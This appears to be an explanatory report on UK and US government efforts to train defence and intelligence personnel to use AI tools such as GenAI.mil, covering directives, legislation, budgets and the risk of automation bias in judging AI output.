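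Emma Lewell, who presented the report, told the Commons that the MPs could not get all the information they wanted and still lacked a clear picture of what the ministry was doing with AI (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Emma Lewell and Dave Robertson*, 2025). She asked the ministry to be clearer about which skills it needs and which it lacks. The report is therefore better evidence that the ministry could not describe its skills gap than of the gap's size. Labour MPs held most of the committee's seats, but their party had been in government for only six months, so much of the criticism fell on the previous government.

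The government replied in April 2025, in the Defence Committee's *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025). Skills gaps remained a concern 15 months later, in July 2026, when the National Audit Office, Parliament's independent spending watchdog, called for a clearer picture of gaps in AI, data and cyber skills in *Effective government workforce planning is key*. That review covered staffing across the whole public sector, drew on years of earlier audits and did not single out defence.

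The British government wants its digital, data and cyber profession to grow from about 5% of the civil service to 10% by 2030, according to a government document published by UK Parliament. This target has the same weakness as a vacancy count. A department with 1,000 staff, 50 of them in the profession, could reach 10% by reclassifying another 50 people who already do similar work.

The government's target also leaves out most of the people whom AI will affect. The National Audit Office reports that 76% of civil servants expect AI to change how they do their jobs within five years. Even if the government meets its target and everyone in the profession is among that 76%, about two-thirds of civil servants would expect AI to change their work but be outside the profession.

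Defence training budgets are also under pressure. The Ministry of Defence cut the armed forces' proposed spending on readiness, including training, to bring its investment plan closer to its budget. It accepts that its savings will create capability gaps, according to the National Audit Office's *£298bn defence plan lays foundations for SDR delivery, but cost pressures remain*. These were cuts to proposals, so actual spending on training may not fall. The auditors did not report AI training separately.

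### What is known about intelligence agencies?

GAO's 2023 audit covered three of the nine defence intelligence organisations and offers some evidence of how they track AI skills. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had added AI-related skills to its personnel records, and managers found suitable people through informal word searches. Such searches could miss people who hadn't filled in their records or had used different terms, such as "image classification" when the manager searched for "machine learning".

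GAO chose these organisations partly because they had received good reviews for their use of AI, so others may well be less organised. The audit did not cover the CIA, which is not part of the Defense Department.

The effect of the 2025 cuts on intelligence staff is even harder to see. GAO left the intelligence agencies out when it chose parts of the department for closer study, because their civilian staffing budgets are classified. The agencies also have good reason not to publish their skills gaps, since adversaries could use a list of them to work out where mistakes are likely. The lack of public reports therefore doesn't mean the gaps are small.

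## What training do governments require and pay for?

Governments rarely test how well their staff judge AI output, but several sets of rules now call for AI training. These rules differ in whom they cover, whether they are binding, and whether the training addresses judging AI advice.

| Rule | Who has to act | Who gets trained, and in what | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | States that endorse it | People who use or approve military AI: its capabilities and limits, and automation bias | Not legally binding |
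| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023) | US armed services and defence agencies | Operators and commanders of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons: how the weapon works, its limits and the law of war | Binding inside the Pentagon |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026, section 1512 | Secretary of Defense | Defence workforce: training as part of an AI security policy, due by 16 June 2026 | Law |
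| Same act, section 1515 | Secretary of Defense | All troops and civilian staff: cybersecurity problems that AI creates, due by 18 December 2026 | Law |
| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 (2026) | Secretary of Defense and Director of National Intelligence | "Relevant personnel": how to use AI, its capabilities and its limits, due by 3 October 2026 | Order to officials, subject to funding |

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closest to addressing the problem that experiments have measured. Under the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states should train people to understand a system's capabilities and limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This covers planning software as well as weapons, and commanders who approve a system as well as the operators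 who use it. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* explains that the guidelines are not legally binding. The provision also sets no standard for how much training is enough or how a state would show that it worked.

At a later summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed 20 voluntary principles that included training for personnel who operate military AI, according to Dawn. The other 50 may have had no objection to training, since the principles also covered human responsibility for weapons and sharing information on national oversight.

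### Which operators must the Pentagon certify?

The main binding rule in the United States is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The heads of the armed services and defence agencies must certify that operators have the training to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must review this training periodically, and it must prepare operators and commanders for realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to interfere.

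Three senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before units can use them. The officials have to verify that the training has been shown to allow that level of human judgement, a higher standard than proof of attendance. If a weapon's algorithms or intended targets later change substantially, it needs a new review, in which the Pentagon can ask whether operators need retraining.

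Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against time-critical or massed attacks. The exemption probably covers a Patriot battery guarding a base, even though Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Crews of exempt weapons still need certified training, but the three reviewing officials do not check it. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

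The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon. Its certification rule therefore does not apply to the soldiers who supervise Army Cyber Command's agents or to analysts who read AI summaries.

Maven is harder to classify under the directive. The directive counts weapon systems that point out possible targets to an operator as semi-autonomous, but Maven is targeting software and does not fire anything. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people still apply the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to the drone or munition and overlook the software that directs it. They would extend the directive to any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would bring much more targeting software, and its users, under the training requirement.

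The Pentagon had an opportunity to make this change in 2026. NSPM-11, signed by President Trump on 5 June, gave it until 3 September to update the directive. Two weeks after the deadline, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 version, and no replacement appears to have become public since. The article covers a congressional hearing at which Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, called for specialised training for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems. The 2023 text leaves out many of these people or covers them only arguably.

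### What have Congress and the White House ordered?

The US defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law on 18 December 2025, gives the Pentagon a year from that date to add AI to its mandatory cybersecurity training. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515 ("Incorporation of artificial intelligence considerations into cybersecurity training")* (2025) reproduces the provision, which applies to members of the armed forces and civilian employees but does not mention contractors, although they can also use the Pentagon's AI tools.

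The new material must cover the "unique cybersecurity challenges posed by the use of artificial intelligence". That could mean a lesson on fake messages written by AI or the danger of pasting sensitive data into a chatbot. Both would be useful, but neither would teach an analyst to notice that an AI summary has left out a contrary report.

Section 1512 of the same act required a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* lists workforce training among the policy's required contents. The policy covers threats such as poisoned data and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Learning about these threats might make operators more careful, because an AI that an enemy has tampered with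 can give bad advice while appearing to work normally.

Congress went further in requiring tests of AI models. The act orders a Pentagon team to set performance standards and testing procedures for the models, and tells the intelligence agencies to develop testing standards for common uses of AI. The Congressional Research Service's summary lists no matching requirement to test the people who use the models. An agency could therefore comply fully with the act and know how often its model is wrong without knowing how often its analysts notice the errors.

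The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has the broadest training requirement. It gave the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, 120 days to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum". The curriculum must teach staff to use AI in line with official guidance and keep them up to date on what the most advanced models can and cannot do. The requirement covers the CIA and other agencies that the Pentagon's directive does not. It also suits fast-changing models better than a one-off course would, because staff must "maintain" their knowledge.

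The memorandum leaves agencies to decide who counts as "relevant personnel", how many hours of training to require and whether to test people. It does not mention automation bias. The Pentagon could start from the six training groups it created in 2020. The curriculum was due by 3 October, but there appears to be no public report that it was delivered. Some of it may be classified.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum's deadlines support that reading. It calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay", and gives agencies 120 days both to speed up purchasing and to prepare the curriculum. It does not require anyone to finish a course before getting a tool.

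### GenAI.mil

By then the Pentagon had given most of its staff access to AI. On 9 December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website where troops, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini, for sensitive but unclassified work. Federal Times reported that the department would offer all employees free training to build their confidence and teach them to get the most out of the tools.

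The platform passed a million users in its first two months (Collins, 2026, *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*). By early July it had almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), though two weeks later MeriTalk, citing senior officials, reported 1.5 million. Even the higher figure implies that growth slowed from more than 500,000 new users a month to about 150,000. The platform is meant for more than three million people, so somewhat over half had tried it.

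Those who had not may be harder to reach. Maj. Christopher Clark, who leads the Marine Corps' work on AI, said at a July event that some Marines "just jump in and use it" while others are very hesitant. He called training the key to adoption and advised leaders to show people how the platform could help with their own jobs. His advice is meant to get hesitant people started, but someone who already uses the tool for everything may need training to use it more selectively.

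In May 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI office set up the GenAI.mil Task Force, a 180-day pilot led by an Air Force captain and an Army captain. It places technical experts in operational units to build AI into live missions. Unlike a general online course, an expert who sits with a staff can see which tasks suit the tool and which mistakes people miss. If the pilot began when the Pentagon announced it on 20 May, it ended in mid-November. No results appear to be public yet, and Collins does not say how many experts or units took part.

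Users had also built more than 100,000 AI agents by July, about one for every 15 users. An industry adviser quoted by MeriTalk said most of this work dealt with universal "paperwork-type" problems and kept agents away from combat decisions. Building an agent requires different skills from using one, because the builder has to write its instructions, choose its data and test it on difficult cases. Colleagues who use the agent may not know its instructions. If one agent in 100 had a serious flaw, there would be more than 1,000 flawed agents.

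On 31 August the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and a version of xAI's Grok to its generative AI portal, which already offered Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that officials had also planned to include Claude, until Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. Staff who had spent eight months learning where Gemini goes wrong now had three systems to choose from, each with its own weaknesses. They could compare answers, but all three systems could give the same wrong one.

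### Cyber staff and robotics specialists

In November 2026 Mark Gorak, the Pentagon's cyber workforce official, announced in a speech that AI would become a mandatory part of training for every cybersecurity role. Vincent reports that the department now defines 79 such roles, up from 76 a year earlier. Her account of the speech does not give a syllabus, hours, budget or start date.

The requirement could be more useful than the general cybersecurity lesson that Congress ordered, because it can be specific to the job. Someone who sorts suspicious emails could practise finding attacks that an AI has wrongly cleared, which was the weak point in Bono's trial. Someone who writes defensive code needs practice reviewing AI-written code. Most of that advantage disappears if people in all 79 roles take the same introductory module.

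Armed forces are also creating careers around robotic systems. On 1 October 2026 the acting Army secretary ordered the service to expand its career fields in unmanned systems and robotics, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A career field has its own jobs, courses and path to promotion, so people can build up experience instead of moving on after one posting. A Senate proposal for the 2027 authorisation act would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with dedicated career fields and its own budget line, but it is not yet law.

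These careers are for specialists who operate or support drones and ground robots. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to bring in outside expertise by using special hiring and pay powers and starting to set up a reserve of AI experts who do not work for the government. None of this trains the much larger number of officers who will receive recommendations from systems that other people run.

### What does the training cost?

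There appears to be no public figure for what the Pentagon spends on teaching people to use AI. The GenAI.mil sessions are free to attend, but Federal Times does not report how long they last or what they cost the department. NSPM-11 depends on money that Congress has not yet provided, and the provision on AI in cybersecurity training does not specify an amount of funding.

Staff time is probably the largest cost. If each of 1.7 million users spent two hours in training, the total would be 3.4 million hours, or about 1,700 people working full time for a year. Eight hours for each of more than 200,000 cyber staff would add at least 800 working years. Commanders notice when their staff are in class, but these costs rarely appear as a budget line because the department pays the salaries either way.

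Spending on tools is easier to find than spending on training. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on acquiring drones and other autonomous systems, started in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. CSIS reports that the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for the group in fiscal year 2027, about 240 times as much. One thousandth of that request would be $54 million, or about $32 per GenAI.mil user.

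That comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the $54 billion is a request, much of it would probably buy hardware, and some could pay for training drone operators. Without figures for the department's total spending on AI and on AI training, nobody outside it can calculate what share goes to training.

Some training organisations have lost staff or money. The Pentagon office that helps manage education on responsible AI is understaffed and unlikely to fill its vacant posts, according to GAO findings quoted by KJZZ. Part of the problem is that the guidelines it teaches have weak status. They come from a memo, not a formal instruction, according to Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review.

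A legal requirement does not guarantee funding either. Federal law requires the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, intended as a hub for analysis and training on preventing civilian harm. A review published by the department's inspector general in May 2026 found that the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme had lost staff and that funding for its data platform had ended, according to Military Times. These losses could weaken training for people who work with targeting software, because records of past strikes that harmed civilians could give trainers cases with known answers.

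### What do the programmes measure?

Most of the published figures concern use, and say little about skill.

| Measure | Example | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and tools | Almost 1.7 million GenAI.mil users; more than 100,000 agents | How often people use them, and how well |
| Completed training | Certification of weapon operators | Whether operators catch the system's mistakes |
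| Confidence | A stated aim of the GenAI.mil sessions | Whether the confidence is justified |
| Performance | Gorak's plan to test job applicants on a simulated network | Results, and whether the test includes wrong AI advice |

User numbers can matter, since training has no effect on someone who never opens the tool. But someone who logged in once in December counts the same as someone who uses Gemini for every report. Neither Collins nor MeriTalk reports how many users took the training, so those who did can't be compared with those who didn't.

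Confidence is a risky goal for training. More of it may help a nervous user with good judgement, but someone who already accepts every answer will only accept them faster. The Pentagon's launch publicity may have encouraged people to accept answers uncritically by promising that connecting Gemini to Google Search would "dramatically reduce" the risk of made-up ones. That may be true, but assurances about quality can also make people less careful, as they did with the West Point cadets.

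Directive 3000.09 comes closest to requiring a measure of performance, because officials must verify that the training for some weapons works. The public text does not explain how a service should show this, so a service could count how many planted errors operators catch in exercises, or it could collect favourable comments from instructors.

### Should people get the tools before the training?

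The argument for rapid access is that people learn a tool by using it. A course can explain that language models make things up, but a user who finds an invented regulation in their own memo will probably remember it better. Courses also go out of date quickly. Lessons written for GenAI.mil's launch would have covered only one of the three model families it offered nine months later. Bondar and Mande similarly think that software for directing drones stays useful only if the people who fight with it keep using it. Ukraine's Delta, for example, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and grew as soldiers asked for more features. Bondar and Mande want the US military to experiment with autonomy during training and exercises, where mistakes do less harm than in a war.

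Delta's users, however, found out quickly when the software was wrong, while office workers often do not. A travel form with a mistake gets sent back, but a summary that leaves out an important paragraph usually doesn't. Suppose a staff officer reads 100 AI summaries, five of which omit something important, and notices one of the five. To the officer, the tool appears to have been right 99 times out of 100, so checking the next summary seems like a waste of time. In this situation, more use makes the officer's judgement of the tool worse.

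Experiments partly support both sides. In Bahner's study, students who had only heard a warning about an automated aid mostly missed its first silent failure, but did about as well as the trained group on a later one. They had learned by using the aid, but only after missing a fault, which is acceptable when the result is a badly formatted briefing but not when it is a strike on a school. The experiment with software developers suggests that unguided users can settle into habits that teach them little.

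No published study appears to have compared military units that got an AI tool first with units that trained first. The GenAI.mil Task Force could have provided such a test if the Pentagon had randomly chosen which units received experts early and tested every unit on the same cases before and after. Until someone does this, it is sensible to base training requirements on how quickly users discover their mistakes. For travel forms and meeting notes, the Pentagon lost little by opening the platform before most people had trained. The case for requiring people to catch planted mistakes before they get an account is much stronger for targeting and intelligence, where an error may stay hidden until it has killed someone or misled a government.
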